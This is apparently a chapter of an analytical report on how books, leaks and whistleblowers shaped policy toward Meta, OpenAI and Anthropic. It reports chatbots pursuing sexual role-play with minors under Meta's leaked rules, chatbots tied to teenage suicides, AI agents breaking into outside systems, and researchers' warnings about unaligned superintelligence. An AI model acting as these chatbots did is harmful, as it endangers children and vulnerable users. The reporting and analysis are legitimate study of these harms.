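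A refusal like this affects who talks to the reporter. People who left the company angry will often talk anyway, while contented staff have less reason to take the risk. Hao interviewed too many people to have heard only from the disgruntled, but her book probably still overrepresents their views.

A subject's cooperation skews the evidence the other way. Sebastian Mallaby's 2026 biography of Demis Hassabis, *The Infinity Machine*, is based on more than thirty hours of conversation with Hassabis, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Sebastian Mallaby’s New CFR Book Details the Rise of DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis*. These authorised disclosures gave Mallaby scenes that a leak would be unlikely to supply. The Wire singles out one on a Seoul street at midnight, when Hassabis had just celebrated the victory of DeepMind's Go program and was already saying that protein folding was within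 reach.

Mallaby addresses awkward subjects despite his access. The Wire's reviewer credits him with returning repeatedly to safety and describing a series of failed governance experiments, from the independent panel that reviewed DeepMind's health work to OpenAI's nonprofit board. The failures include Hassabis's own hope for an international laboratory modelled on CERN, the European physics centre.

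But being seen as a disappointed idealist suits a chief executive, and much of the evidence about what Hassabis wanted comes from Hassabis himself. Digitopoly's *Book review* (2026) calls the biography "charming" and praises its intimacy, but these qualities make it easier to forget that he chose which memories to share. The two books are therefore best judged against each other, since Mallaby's is most useful on how Hassabis thinks and Olson's unnamed sources are a better check on how Google treated DeepMind.

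### Hao's comparison with empires

Karen Hao's *Empire of AI* compares the leading AI companies to colonial empires, which took resources that belonged to others, profited from cheap labour, controlled what people could know, and justified all this as a civilising mission. She argues that the companies similarly train models on writers' and artists' work without permission, use poorly paid workers to label and clean data, hire a large share of the researchers who might otherwise criticise them, and promise that AGI will benefit everyone.

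The idea was not entirely new. The scholars Nick Couldry and Ulises Mejias had been writing about "data colonialism" since before ChatGPT, and Hao had published a series on AI and colonialism in MIT Technology Review in 2022. Few people outside the field had read either. Hao's book brought the argument to a mass audience, and reviewers adopted its terms. Science News, for example, used the headline *Does the AI industry operate like a modern colonial empire?*

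The comparison has an obvious weakness, because colonial empires conquered people by force. Hao acknowledges in the book that AI companies don't practise that kind of violence, but says they share the empires' pattern of extraction. That is a reasonable reply, but it leaves out consent. A town council that wants the tax revenue can approve a data centre, and voters can remove the council for doing so. The comparison fits the Kenyan workers, who had few other jobs to choose from, better than it fits such a council.

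Hao has had many opportunities to spread the frame. Her calendar for April to June 2026 listed sixteen stops in eleven countries, including RightsCon, a conference for digital rights campaigners, and an event in Brussels at the Heinrich Böll Stiftung, a foundation close to the German Green party. In May she told a London audience that a coalition against the industry was growing, according to Cadwalladr (2026), who interviewed her there.

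Such invitations show that campaigners and people around politics wanted to hear Hao, but not that the comparison changed the outcome of any dispute. The best-known disputes in the book began years earlier. Residents of Cerrillos, in Santiago, were fighting Google's planned data centre by 2019. In 2024, after an environmental court had partly reversed its permit, Google said it would start again with a design that used far less water. In May of that year, 97 Kenyan data workers and content moderators wrote to President Joe Biden that their conditions amounted to "modern day slavery". They described the problem in their own words, and Hao learned about it partly from people like them.

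Some influence may since have run in the other direction. A union organiser who can say that her members' complaint is part of a worldwide pattern has a stronger case than one with a single grievance. But showing an effect on policy would require a decision that the "empire" frame helped to win. Disputes over data centres usually also involve electricity bills, noise and water, so a planning committee could hear the "empire" argument and still base its vote on electricity bills. Hao's readership and tour are not enough to show an effect on a law, a planning decision or a labour contract.

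### *Careless People* and the arbitration order

Wynn-Williams, a former New Zealand diplomat, joined Facebook in 2011 and became its director of global public policy. She argues in her memoir that Mark Zuckerberg, Sheryl Sandberg and other executives acquired enormous power and cared very little about the harm they did with it. Her evidence is what she saw and heard, supported in places by internal emails and documents.

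Sarah Wynn-Williams's most important disclosures in *Careless People* concerned Facebook's efforts to enter the Chinese market, which she wrote included working on censorship tools and offering access to users' data. She also wrote that the company detected when teenage girls deleted selfies and showed them beauty advertisements at that moment. She accused Joel Kaplan, her manager, of sexually harassing her. Facebook cleared him in an internal inquiry in 2017, shortly before firing her. Meta calls the book "divorced from reality", and some former colleagues dispute particular scenes, though she is the only witness who has spoken about many of them.

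Meta tried to stop Wynn-Williams with the severance agreement she had signed that September. Her *Complaint* (2026), which opened her later lawsuit, quotes the non-disparagement clause, which forbids "disparaging, critical or otherwise detrimental comments" about the company and its staff. The agreement also sent disputes to arbitration, a private process in which a paid arbitrator decides instead of a judge.

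The company moved quickly. On 7 March 2025, four days before the American publication date, it filed an arbitration claim against Wynn-Williams and her publisher, Macmillan, and asked for an emergency order. The arbitrator, Nicholas Gowen, held a hearing on publication day. Wynn-Williams wasn't there. She says Meta had sent the notice to an old email address that no longer worked, although it had others for her. On 12 March Gowen ruled that Meta would otherwise suffer "immediate and irreparable loss", as Insurance Journal (2025) reported. His order told Wynn-Williams to:

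- stop making critical comments about Meta, whether or not she believed they were true
- stop promoting the book, on a tour or in any other way
- stop publishing or distributing it, as far as that was in her control
- stop repeating her earlier criticisms, and retract them wherever she could.

Gowen could not block the book itself, because Macmillan had never signed the severance agreement. He also did not decide whether anything in the book was false. Macmillan pointed this out in a statement to Fortune (2025) and said it would keep promoting the book, which became a bestseller. The order therefore left the book on sale but kept its author from publicizing it, and publicity is what gives a book a longer life than an article. The free-speech group PEN America accused Meta of hypocrisy, because Meta had loosened its hate speech rules a few months earlier in the name of free expression.

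Meta has a serious argument, because Wynn-Williams was a senior executive who agreed not to criticise the company and, according to Law360's *Facebook Whistleblower Fights For Right To Promote Memoir*, accepted $780,000. She replies that she had little choice because she was recovering from a life-threatening illness, her family needed the health insurance, and Facebook owed her more than $300,000 in travel expenses, some of them for Zuckerberg's hotel rooms. She adds that Facebook said in 2018 that it would stop forcing harassment claims into arbitration, and that in 2022 Meta's board told shareholders it didn't require staff to keep quiet about harassment. Those statements support her right to discuss Kaplan's conduct much more strongly than they support the chapters on China.

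### The Senate hearing and afterwards

Wynn-Williams was still able to testify to Congress after Gowen's ruling. She appeared under oath four weeks later, on 9 April 2025, before a Senate Judiciary subcommittee chaired by Josh Hawley, who had obtained Google's final answer on Dragonfly six years earlier. She said Meta's executives had repeatedly undermined US national security and had lied about China to employees, shareholders and Congress. She described censorship tools built for Beijing and a planned data link that could have exposed Americans' information. She also said Facebook had removed the account of Guo Wengui, a Chinese dissident living in the United States, under pressure from Chinese officials. Facebook had said at the time that Guo had published other people's personal details.

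Her testimony on AI attracted particular attention. She said that Facebook had briefed Chinese officials on AI and other new technologies from 2015, and she linked those briefings to DeepSeek, the Chinese AI developer, through Llama, a model that Meta had released openly. She had direct knowledge of the briefings, but she had left the company in August 2017, more than five years before the first Llama model, so the link to DeepSeek was an inference. Meta called her testimony false and correctly noted that it didn't operate its services in China. But she was mainly describing what the company had tried to do there, and Meta also earns billions from Chinese advertisers.

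Senators of both parties took her seriously. A week before the hearing, the leaders of a Senate investigations panel had asked Meta for records of its plans for China. On 13 May Chuck Grassley wrote to Zuckerberg about the harassment allegations and reproduced some of Kaplan's emails. Two days later he introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act. Her case probably strengthened his interest, but he had been pursuing OpenAI's contracts since the previous summer, and the bill's sponsors cited those contracts. The book and the hearing clearly led to congressional inquiries, but no effect on a statute can be shown.

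According to her complaint, she also sent the SEC a 78-page report in April 2024, almost a year before the book came out, and complained to the Department of Justice in March 2025. The memoir received far more public attention than either filing.

Meta is still seeking $50,000 for each breach of the agreement, Ortutay (2026) reported in *‘Careless People’ author claims Meta surveilled her for a year* when Wynn-Williams sued the company that June. She alleges that Meta sent people to photograph her at public appearances, and that it objected even to a British festival panel where she sat without speaking, because the other panellists were critics of the company. Meta responded that she was using the courts to sell books. A federal judge heard her request to throw out the order in August.

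The order was still in force in late November, when Wynn-Williams gave the annual Orwell Lecture in London. She had to avoid speaking directly about her own experience, as Political Quarterly's *The Modern Memory Hole* describes. In *Emily Maitlis’s diary* (2026), the broadcaster who did Wynn-Williams's only interview about the book so far writes that Wynn-Williams technically can't be near a copy, even in an airport bookshop. The order contains no such rule, but it forbids "further promoting" the book, and with $50,000 at stake each time, a cautious person will avoid anything that might count. In an essay quoted by Wilkins (2026) in *Meta Has Legally Gagged a Former Employee From Spilling Its Dark Secrets*, Wynn-Williams wrote that she had begun to censor herself without meaning to.

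Maitlis also mentions a British ban on NDAs that cover up harassment or discrimination, which starts in January 2027. Louise Haigh, a Labour MP, raised Wynn-Williams's case in a Commons debate on the legislation in September 2025. But the government had already proposed the ban that July, and campaigners had been demanding one since the Harvey Weinstein scandal of 2017, so the case was at most an additional argument for it. The ban also wouldn't cover most of *Careless People*, because a company's dealings with a foreign government are neither harassment nor discrimination.

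### The OpenAI Files and the restructuring

On 18 June 2025, a month after Hao's and Hagey's books, two campaign groups released a 50-page report called the OpenAI Files. According to the Tech Oversight Project's *The OpenAI Files Document Broken Promises, Safety Compromises, Conflicts of Interest* (2025), the report drew on more than 200 sources, including testimony from dozens of former employees. Despite its title, the report mainly compiled published material, such as the exit agreements, the complaints about rushed safety tests and the accounts of Altman's dismissal.

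OpenAI wanted to restructure so that it could raise money more easily, and it needed the attorneys general of Delaware, where it was incorporated, and California, where it had its headquarters, not to object. Both are responsible for making sure that charities stick to their purpose. The report recommended that the authorities preserve the caps on investors' profits, keep the mission ahead of commercial interests and set up strong oversight.

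Field (2025), in *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI*, writes that on 19 August a man brought legal papers from OpenAI to the home of Tyler Johnston, the founder and only employee of the Midas Project, the other group behind the report. OpenAI was fighting Elon Musk's lawsuit and wanted to know whether Musk was funding the campaigns against it.

Kathy Jennings, Delaware's attorney general, announced on 28 October 2025 that she would not object to OpenAI's recapitalization. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists the conditions. The nonprofit would appoint the directors of the new for-profit company and could remove them. On safety and security, those directors would have to consider only the mission, not shareholders' interests. A safety committee of the nonprofit's board could halt the release of a model.

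Two of these conditions resemble what the OpenAI Files had asked for, but the timing is evidence against a large effect. In early May 2025, OpenAI abandoned its original plan to end the nonprofit's control, after what Jennings describes as prompting by her and Rob Bonta, her Californian counterpart. This was more than six weeks before the report and two weeks before Hao's and Hagey's books. Jennings also says the priority of the safety mission was one of her main concerns from the start. The report's demand for profit caps was not met, as her conditions don't include them.

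Jennings's announcement doesn't name the OpenAI Files or any of the books, and the attorneys general had many other sources. Meta had urged Bonta in December 2024 to block the conversion, as The Markup (2025) noted, and Musk was suing over it. In April 2025 former OpenAI employees and others argued in an open letter, covered by Fortune, that the conversion would betray the public, whom the charity was meant to benefit. A separate petition worried OpenAI enough that its lawyers sent Bonta a 13-page rebuttal, which leaked to the newsletter Obsolete. In September Bonta and Jennings wrote to the company about reported deaths of ChatGPT users, which would explain their interest in the safety committee even if the OpenAI Files had no influence on them.

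Staff in either office may have read the OpenAI Files, which collected the company's history in one place. But neither the report nor any of the books can be shown to have affected the terms of the restructuring.

An earlier disclosure is more likely to have prompted Jennings's review. Jennings says she opened it on 9 October 2024 "in reaction to news" of OpenAI's planned conversion. OpenAI didn't set out its plan publicly until that December, so the news was most likely press coverage that began with a Reuters story of 25 September, which relied on unnamed sources.

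## Leaked company documents and the officials who acted on them, 2025–2026

It is hard to tell which disclosures the attorneys general had read before they set their terms for OpenAI. It is much clearer what the officials who confronted Meta in August 2025 had read, because they quoted a leaked document in their letters. Reuters described Meta's internal chatbot rules on 14 August. A senator opened an investigation the next day, and 44 attorneys general wrote to the industry within two weeks.

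### Meta's rules for its chatbots

Meta's "GenAI: Content Risk Standards" ran to more than 200 pages and defined which answers staff and contractors should treat as acceptable when building and training Meta AI, the company's assistant, and the chatbots on Facebook, WhatsApp and Instagram. According to the document, Meta's chief ethicist and its legal, public policy and engineering staff had approved it.

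Global News' *Meta AI rules let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids, report shows*, which carries the Reuters report, says the rules allowed a chatbot to "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual". In one example it could praise the body of a shirtless eight-year-old, although another rule forbade it to describe a child under 13 as sexually desirable. It could write a paragraph arguing that Black people are less intelligent than white people. It could also invent a story that a living British royal had a sexually transmitted infection, as long as it added that the story was untrue. If a user asked for a topless picture of Taylor Swift, the rules suggested drawing her with an enormous fish instead.

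Meta confirmed that the document was genuine. Its spokesman Andy Stone said the examples involving children "were and are erroneous and inconsistent with our policies", and that the company had removed them. He acknowledged that Meta had enforced its policies inconsistently. Meta hadn't revised the other passages Reuters asked about, and it declined to share the new version. In another statement, quoted in Axios' *Meta chatbot flirting with children requires investigation, senator says*, the company said the examples and notes were separate from its policies and showed "teams grappling with different hypothetical scenarios".

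This defence is hard to reconcile with the list of approvers. Several departments could have missed a bad example in a document of that length, particularly if nobody read all of it, but then their approvals didn't mean much. Senator Ed Markey also pointed out that Meta says it doesn't allow young children on its platforms, yet its staff had repeatedly written examples of chatbots talking to them.

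The rules were still weaker evidence than some officials claimed. They set the limit of what a contractor should let through, and the document said that acceptable answers weren't necessarily "ideal or even preferable". They can't show how often a chatbot talked to a real child in this way. BBC's *Meta investigated over AI having 'sensual' chats with children* reported that Senator Josh Hawley, when announcing his investigation, wrote that Meta had programmed its chatbots for "explicit" talk with eight-year-olds. The example about an eight-year-old was disturbing, but it wasn't explicit, and it contained no instruction to start such a conversation.

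Reuters didn't identify who supplied the document. SiliconANGLE (2025) attributed the leak to a Meta employee, which is likely, but Reuters didn't report that. The source's identity matters less here than it did for Reuters' story about Q*, because Meta could confirm or deny that the document was authentic.

Meta removed the passages about children after Reuters sent it questions in early August, so the leak had its first effect before the public or any senator had heard of the document. Markey later wrote that Meta left the rules alone until the Reuters report made them public, which gets the order slightly wrong. Meta seems to have acted because it expected publicity. It linked the deletion to Reuters' questions, and no other cause for the timing is apparent.

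The programmer Simon Willison was frustrated for a different reason: he wanted AI labs to be more open about such decisions. In *Meta’s AI rules have let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids*, Willison (2025) commented that internal rules like these are some of the best available documentation of how an AI system can be expected to behave, though he understood why Meta had kept them confidential.

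### Letters and investigations

Hawley called for an investigation on the day of the report and opened one on 15 August. He could do so at once because he chaired the Senate subcommittee that had heard testimony from Sarah Wynn-Williams in April. In *Hawley Letter to Meta re AI Chatbots Engaging Romantically with Kids* (Hawley, 2025), he demanded every draft and final version of the standards by 19 September, along with records showing who approved them, how long they applied, and who decided to remove the passages.

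Four days later ten senators from both parties, led by Brian Schatz, asked Mark Zuckerberg eleven questions in a U.S. Senate letter (2025), which Hawley also signed. The footnotes cite both the Reuters report on the rules and a second Reuters story from the same day, about a retired man who died after setting out to meet a Meta chatbot that had invited him. His death was therefore one reason for the senators' alarm, but the letter doesn't show how much it contributed.

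Markey (2025) wrote on 8 September to ask for a copy of the standards and to urge Meta to keep minors off its chatbots altogether. He had first made the request about minors in September 2023, and Meta had disregarded it. The leak gave him a much better argument for the same policy, which is how Birkland thought focusing events help advocates.

The attorneys general sent their letter to Meta, Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies on 25 August, warning them that "if you knowingly harm kids, you will answer for it". The signatories came from 42 states and two territories, according to MLex's *More than 40 US state AGs demand companies end predatory AI interactions* (2025). The Tennessee Attorney General's *Attorney General Skrmetti Leads 44 States in Demanding Companies End Predatory AI* (2025) presents the letter as a response to the revelations about Meta.

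Texas is a less convincing example of the leak's influence, despite the timing. Its attorney general announced an investigation of Meta AI Studio, a tool for building chatbots, on 18 August. But PPC Land reported that the investigation concerned privacy law and chatbots that posed as mental health services, neither of which featured in the leaked passages about children.

By the end of August, Meta had also announced that it would train its chatbots to avoid sexual content, self-harm and eating disorders in conversations with teenagers, according to BABL AI's *Senator Hawley Opens Probe Into Meta’s AI Policies Following Child Safety Concerns*. The training on sexual content fits the leak, while the training on self-harm and eating disorders suggests that Meta was also responding to a wider worry about chatbots and mental health.

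It is less clear what Hawley's investigation found, and the public has still learned more about the standards from Reuters than from Congress. Zuckerberg turned down an invitation to testify, and BABL AI wrote that Meta handed over some materials.

### The teenagers' deaths

Parents had begun bringing a more serious complaint to officials before the leak. Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, killed himself in 2024 after forming a romantic attachment to a chatbot made by the start-up Character.AI, and his mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, killed himself in April 2025 after long conversations about suicide with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI on 26 August.

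Hawley's investigation, the Schatz letter and the attorneys general's letter all came before the Raines' lawsuit, so the lawsuit can't have prompted them. The attorneys general mentioned earlier allegations that chatbots had encouraged suicide, but they put Meta's rules first. From September onwards, officials were reacting to both the rules and the deaths.

On 11 September the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, ordered seven companies to explain how they tested and monitored chatbots that act as companions to children. The commissioners voted 3–0 to issue the orders (FTC, 2025). They used a power to conduct studies without a specific law enforcement purpose, so they weren't accusing any company of breaking the law.

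Two of the three commissioners published their reasons. Meador (2025), in *Statement of Commissioner Mark R. Meador*, began with Adam Raine's death, then turned to newspaper reports of chatbots in sexual conversations with minors before quoting Meta's rules. Holyoak (2025), in *Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak*, cited the Wall Street Journal's April 2025 report on Meta's chatbots but didn't mention the rules. She was concerned that companies might have ignored warnings from their own employees.

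Holyoak had also wanted the study for months. In *Protecting Children and Teens in the Attention Economy*, a speech from 4 June, Holyoak (2025) called for this kind of inquiry into companion chatbots. A footnote quotes her 22 April recommendation for research on chatbots and children, made four days before the Journal's report. The leaked rules may have made the FTC act sooner or helped win Meador's vote, but the study probably didn't depend on them.

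The FTC still hadn't published its findings in late June 2026, when its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, argued that lawmakers needed empirical evidence because the debate revolved around anecdotes and high-profile incidents (Miller and Swift, 2026, *US FTC's study on chatbot industry could shape future legislation, Ferguson says*). His criticism was fair, since the debate had relied mostly on one leaked rulebook and a few terrible cases. But the study he was recommending had already been under way for nine months, and legislators had not waited for it.

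The leak started a congressional inquiry that gradually came to focus on the deaths. Three parents testified to Hawley's subcommittee in mid-September. Two days later he sent document requests to Character.AI, Google, OpenAI and Snap as well as Meta. He wrote in the letters, which appear in his office's *Hawley Expands Investigation, Demands Documents from Big Tech on AI Chatbot Policies* (2025), that the testimony had expanded the investigation.

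Hawley introduced the GUARD Act in October. It would ban AI companions for minors, make chatbots disclose that they aren't human, and impose criminal penalties on companies whose chatbots engage in sexually explicit conduct with minors or urge them to harm themselves. Bereaved parents were present on 30 April 2026 when the Senate Judiciary Committee approved the bill unanimously, as his office announced in *Senator Hawley’s GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee* (2026).

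The bill's sponsors credited those parents. According to Medill, Northwestern University's journalism school, Hawley told the committee that the bill was the Senate's response to chatbots grooming children and driving them to suicide. In remarks published by his Senate office, co-author Richard Blumenthal thanked the parents for their leadership and bravery. The leak also deserves some credit because it led to the investigation that gave the parents their hearing, though Hawley might well have held a hearing anyway after the Raines sued.

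The bill's text doesn't settle whether it was a response to Meta's rules. The criminal penalties for sexual conduct look like one, but much of what the rules allowed was romantic without being sexually explicit, and might have escaped the penalties. The ban on companions would cover more of it, but would apply equally to the kind of chatbot Setzer used.

Civil liberties groups say the bill's language is too broad, according to The Record's *Senate Judiciary advances bill that would bar minors from interacting with AI*. The bill also faces competition from four other proposals on children's online safety, some dealing with chatbots, which a Senate committee advanced in August 2026. Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel* forecast a clash with a package the House had already passed, which several senators called "toothless". *Senators still see NDAA as chance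 for online safety legislation* (Mollenkamp, 2026) reported that in mid-November senators still hoped to attach online safety legislation to the annual defence bill.

California acted sooner, with a bill that had little to do with the Meta leak. State senators introduced SB 243 in January 2025, seven months before the leak. The Assembly passed it 59–1 and the Senate 33–3 in September. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 13 October, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. Companies that run companion chatbots must have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts, remind minors that they are talking to a machine, and keep sexual content from them. Families can sue companies that don't comply.

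*First-in-the-Nation AI Chatbot Safeguards Signed into Law*, from the office of the bill's author, Steve Padilla, describes the cases of Setzer and Raine but never mentions Meta's document. Garcia had testified for the bill at several hearings. In a later analysis, the California Senate Judiciary Committee also attributed the law to concern over suicides and self-harm. SiliconANGLE did credit the leak with adding to the bill's momentum, after Raine's death had already brought it a lot of support. The leak may have influenced the debate in its last weeks, but the bill passed by such wide margins that it hardly needed the extra votes.

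Newsom also vetoed a rival bill, AB 1064, which the children's advocacy group Common Sense Media supported. Tech Policy Press reported that TechNet, a lobby group whose members include Meta, thanked him for the veto. Even after the leak, Newsom was still willing to listen to Meta's side of the industry.

### The same reporter, four months earlier

The Wall Street Journal's *Meta's ‘Digital Companions’ Will Talk Sex With Users* (2025) covered Meta's chatbots and children on 26 April, before the Reuters report. Jeff Horwitz, who had received Frances Haugen's documents for the Facebook Files, wrote both articles, the second after he moved from the Journal to Reuters. Because the reporter, company and subject were the same, the two articles are useful for comparing what different kinds of evidence can do.

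Horwitz's report for the Journal relied on unnamed employees, some internal notes, and hundreds of test conversations. The employees said Meta had loosened its rules to permit romantic role-play after Zuckerberg complained that the chatbots were too cautious. Staff had warned that this would give children access to sexual conversations. In the tests, Meta AI pursued such conversations with accounts registered to 13-year-olds, sometimes in the voices of celebrities who had licensed their voices on the understanding that they would not be used this way.

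Meta disputed nearly all of the Journal's reporting. A spokesman called the tests "so manufactured that it's not just fringe, it's hypothetical", and the company denied that Zuckerberg had resisted safeguards. After the Journal shared its findings, however, Meta blocked registered minors from sexual role-play with Meta AI. In further tests just before publication, the chatbot still often allowed such role-play when users merely said they were underage.

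Officials responded quickly to this report as well. Blackburn and Blumenthal (2025) wrote to Zuckerberg three days later, asking for records of how Meta had made its decisions. The two responses differed more in how many officials joined in and what they were prepared to do.

| | Journal report, 26 April 2025 | Reuters report, 14 August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Main evidence | Unnamed staff, internal notes and the paper's own tests | Meta's written rules |
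| Meta's reply | The tests were "manufactured" | The document was genuine, the examples "erroneous" |
| First formal letter from senators | After 3 days | After 1 day, opening an investigation |
| Joint letter from attorneys general | After 31 days, from 28 states | After 11 days, from 42 states and two territories |

The letters suggest a reason. In May, the 28 Republican-led offices had to ask Meta whether it had removed its guardrails and whether minors could still use sexual role-play. The South Carolina Attorney General (2025) published their six questions, nearly all about facts the Journal had already reported. By August, officials no longer needed to ask what Meta's rules had been, and Hawley could request a document by its exact title. He also noted that Meta had admitted the reports were true.

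The rules were also evidence that people at the company had made a decision. When Jonathan Skrmetti, the Tennessee attorney general, released the August letter, he said that an algorithm that goes astray "can be fixed", but that it was another matter for people running a company to adopt guidelines that authorised grooming. A rule approved by a company's lawyers is much harder to explain than a bad conversation, which the company can blame on an unpredictable machine or a manipulative tester.

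The Journal's report was better evidence of danger to children, though. It showed how chatbots behaved with accounts that Meta's systems recognised as belonging to minors, while the standards showed only what the company would tolerate. Officials reacted more strongly to the standards, because they proved who was responsible. That makes sense for prosecutors, who have to show who was at fault, but a legislator who wants to know how many children are at risk would have learned more from the Journal's April report.

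The August reaction was also partly a response to the earlier story. The attorneys general cited both stories, 404 Media reported, and some had been writing to Meta about the same conduct since May. Officials usually respond faster to an article that confirms a suspicion than to the one that first raised it. The two groups of officials also overlapped, so the second letter took less organising. The document's authentication probably explains why Hawley opened an investigation instead of asking more questions, but it explains less of the increase from 28 states to 42.

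### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

On 10 February 2026 an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia, most of them at a secondary school. Later that month the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had flagged the attacker's ChatGPT account the previous June because of conversations about gun violence. About a dozen employees discussed what to do, and some wanted to alert the police. Managers decided against it, and OpenAI only banned the account.

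OpenAI confirmed the most important parts of the Journal's report. It said it had considered referring the account to the Royal Canadian Mounted Police but did not find a credible or imminent plan to hurt anyone, which its threshold for a referral required. It contacted the police after the shooting, so they knew about the account before the public did. The evidence that employees disagreed comes mainly from the Journal's unnamed sources.

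Evan Solomon, Canada's minister for AI, summoned OpenAI's safety staff to Ottawa within days and said afterwards that their proposals had disappointed him. Ministers warned that the government could impose changes if the company didn't make them. OpenAI then promised to refer more cases and to set up a direct contact with the Canadian police. It conceded that it would have reported the account under its new rules. Sam Altman apologised to the town in April.

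A mass shooting is a focusing event even by Birkland's narrow standard, so the government would have responded to the attack in some way. But the attack alone gave nobody a reason to ask about OpenAI's rules for calling the police. The Journal's report did, and both Solomon's summons and OpenAI's promises directly addressed what it revealed. The police investigation might eventually have made the account public, though probably not within two weeks.

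It is less certain that the new threshold is better. The case for it is obvious after eight deaths, but a lower threshold also means reporting more harmless people to the police. People write about violence to a chatbot because they are working on a novel, or are frightened, or are angry and will never act on it. Officials knew of the one user OpenAI should have referred, but had no comparable list of the harmless users it had rightly not reported.

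### The Claude Mythos drafts

In late March 2026 Fortune reported that Anthropic had left nearly 3,000 unpublished files in a data store that anyone could search. One was a draft blog post about Claude Mythos, a model the company hadn't announced. In the draft, Anthropic described the model as far more capable than its earlier ones and warned that it posed serious cybersecurity risks. Anthropic blamed human error in setting up its publishing software and confirmed that it was testing the model.

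Outside researchers found the files and no insider passed them on, so strictly speaking this wasn't a leak. But the drafts were in Anthropic's own words, so the company could hardly deny them, just as Meta could hardly deny its rules.

In the days after the drafts leaked, the most visible reaction came from investors, who sold shares in cybersecurity companies. Anthropic then announced the model on 7 April and restricted it to selected organisations because of its hacking ability. The best-known official response came the same day, when Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve chair Jerome Powell met the heads of large American banks to discuss the risk.

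Officials may have started work privately during that time, but that wouldn't show that the drafts prompted it. Axios reported before the announcement that Anthropic was already briefing senior officials about the model. Those authorised briefings could give the government more information than a draft blog post could. Officials learned from Meta's leaked rules something the company had wanted to hide from them, whereas the Mythos drafts mostly revealed a warning Anthropic was about to publish anyway.

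## Jacob Coxon's resignation and the response in Washington, September 2026

When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, he revealed very little that AI companies' leaders hadn't already said in public, whereas the Claude Mythos drafts had revealed an unannounced product. Yet within three days, dozens of members of Congress were calling for urgent action.

### The posts

Coxon announced his resignation on 8 September 2026 in a seven-post thread on X. He had worked on pretraining, the first stage of training a large model, at both OpenAI and Anthropic. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote. He accused them of "gambling with our lives" by racing to build superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) that could keep improving itself. In the most widely quoted passage, he wrote that AI developers "earnestly believe" it could wipe out humanity by the end of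 the decade. He insisted that this was not a marketing stunt, and that executives who sounded sensible in the press expressed fear in private.

He also tried to explain why people who believe this keep building AI. He wrote that many people at OpenAI haven't really absorbed the stakes, while those at Anthropic have, but think nobody else will act responsibly and so they must build it first. Coxon thought a private company should not be making that gamble. He was fairly hopeful that American companies could agree to slow down together, because AI agents had broken into outside computer systems that summer and frightened the industry. He thought preventing a global race might take a more drastic step, such as a temporary ban on improving models' capabilities.

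The thread contained no memo, email or test result. Coxon named no executive and described no specific lapse at either company. According to Gizmodo's *AI Doomlord Jacob Coxon's Media Tour Has Begun*, he acknowledged that he wasn't revealing secrets about what the industry's leaders believe. His remark about executives' private fears came closest to a leak, but readers couldn't check it because he didn't say who had expressed those fears.

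Coxon did not accuse Anthropic of breaking its own safety rules. In an interview the next day, he told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, that he had not seen the company compromise safety to outlast its competitors. He was worried about where the race would lead, saying, "If you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners." This seems to conflict with his charge that neither company was acting responsibly, unless he meant that joining the race was itself irresponsible. The rest of the thread supports that reading. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, also pointed out that Coxon never called the companies' safety work fake, only inadequate given the pressure on it.

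Axios, which published the interview, called Coxon a whistleblower in its headline. The word fits because he was an insider reporting a danger, but he gave officials nothing specific to investigate.

### Three years or four months

Coxon had worked at Anthropic for only four months, as he told Mills, but the headline of Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) refers to what he saw in three years "at the lab". His first post probably caused the confusion, because he wrote that he had spent three years doing research "at both OpenAI and Anthropic", meaning three years in total. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026) correctly lists OpenAI first. If Coxon moved straight from one to the other, he must have spent more than two and a half years at OpenAI.

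How much weight Coxon's account deserves depends partly on how long he worked at each company. Four months at Anthropic was long enough to find out what his colleagues feared, particularly if they talked about it openly, but rather short for judging how the company behaves when safety conflicts with a deadline. His description of OpenAI rests on much longer experience, although the public confirmations that made his posts famous came from Anthropic.

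Coxon also gave up money. Equity at Anthropic begins to vest after six months, and he left after four, while the company was preparing to go public. Daniel Kokotajlo had risked equity he had already earned at OpenAI, whereas Coxon gave up equity he could have earned by waiting until November. It was still a sacrifice, and a good answer to anyone who suspected him of hyping the company. "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation," he told Mills.

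He kept his equity in OpenAI, so he still had a financial interest. But he had criticised OpenAI just as harshly, and the temporary ban he suggested would presumably hurt both companies.

### What serving staff confirmed

Within hours, two senior researchers who still worked at Anthropic supported him under their own names. Evan Hubinger leads the company's work on alignment science, which aims to get AI systems to pursue the goals their developers intend. "Jacob is correct here," he wrote, and put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10%. He believed Anthropic was trying its best, but wrote that it had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was "not clearly on track" to have one. Samuel Marks leads work on scalable oversight, the problem of supervising AI systems that may be more capable than their supervisors. He wrote that AI developers think their technology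 could cause human extinction, possibly in the next few years, and that more senior employees are generally more concerned. VandeHei and Allen quoted all three men the next morning in *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026).

These replies are strong evidence for a narrow claim. Hubinger is the best witness to his own beliefs, and the head of alignment science was describing his own work when he admitted that his company has no plan for aligning superintelligence. Marks's remark about seniority is weaker evidence because he was generalising from the colleagues he happened to know.

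Their time frames also differ. Coxon wrote of the end of the decade, then a little over four years away, while Hubinger's estimate covered the next ten years, so it would be a mistake to combine them and report that Anthropic's alignment lead sees a 10% chance of extinction by 2030.

None of the three gave evidence that the fear is justified. Colleagues at one company read the same research and talk to one another, so their agreement doesn't amount to three independent findings. VandeHei and Allen called the warnings "impossible to validate or appraise", but also thought it reckless to ignore people who had seen unreleased models. A legislator could reasonably treat the researchers' alarm as a reason to demand the companies' test results, but not as a substitute for those results.

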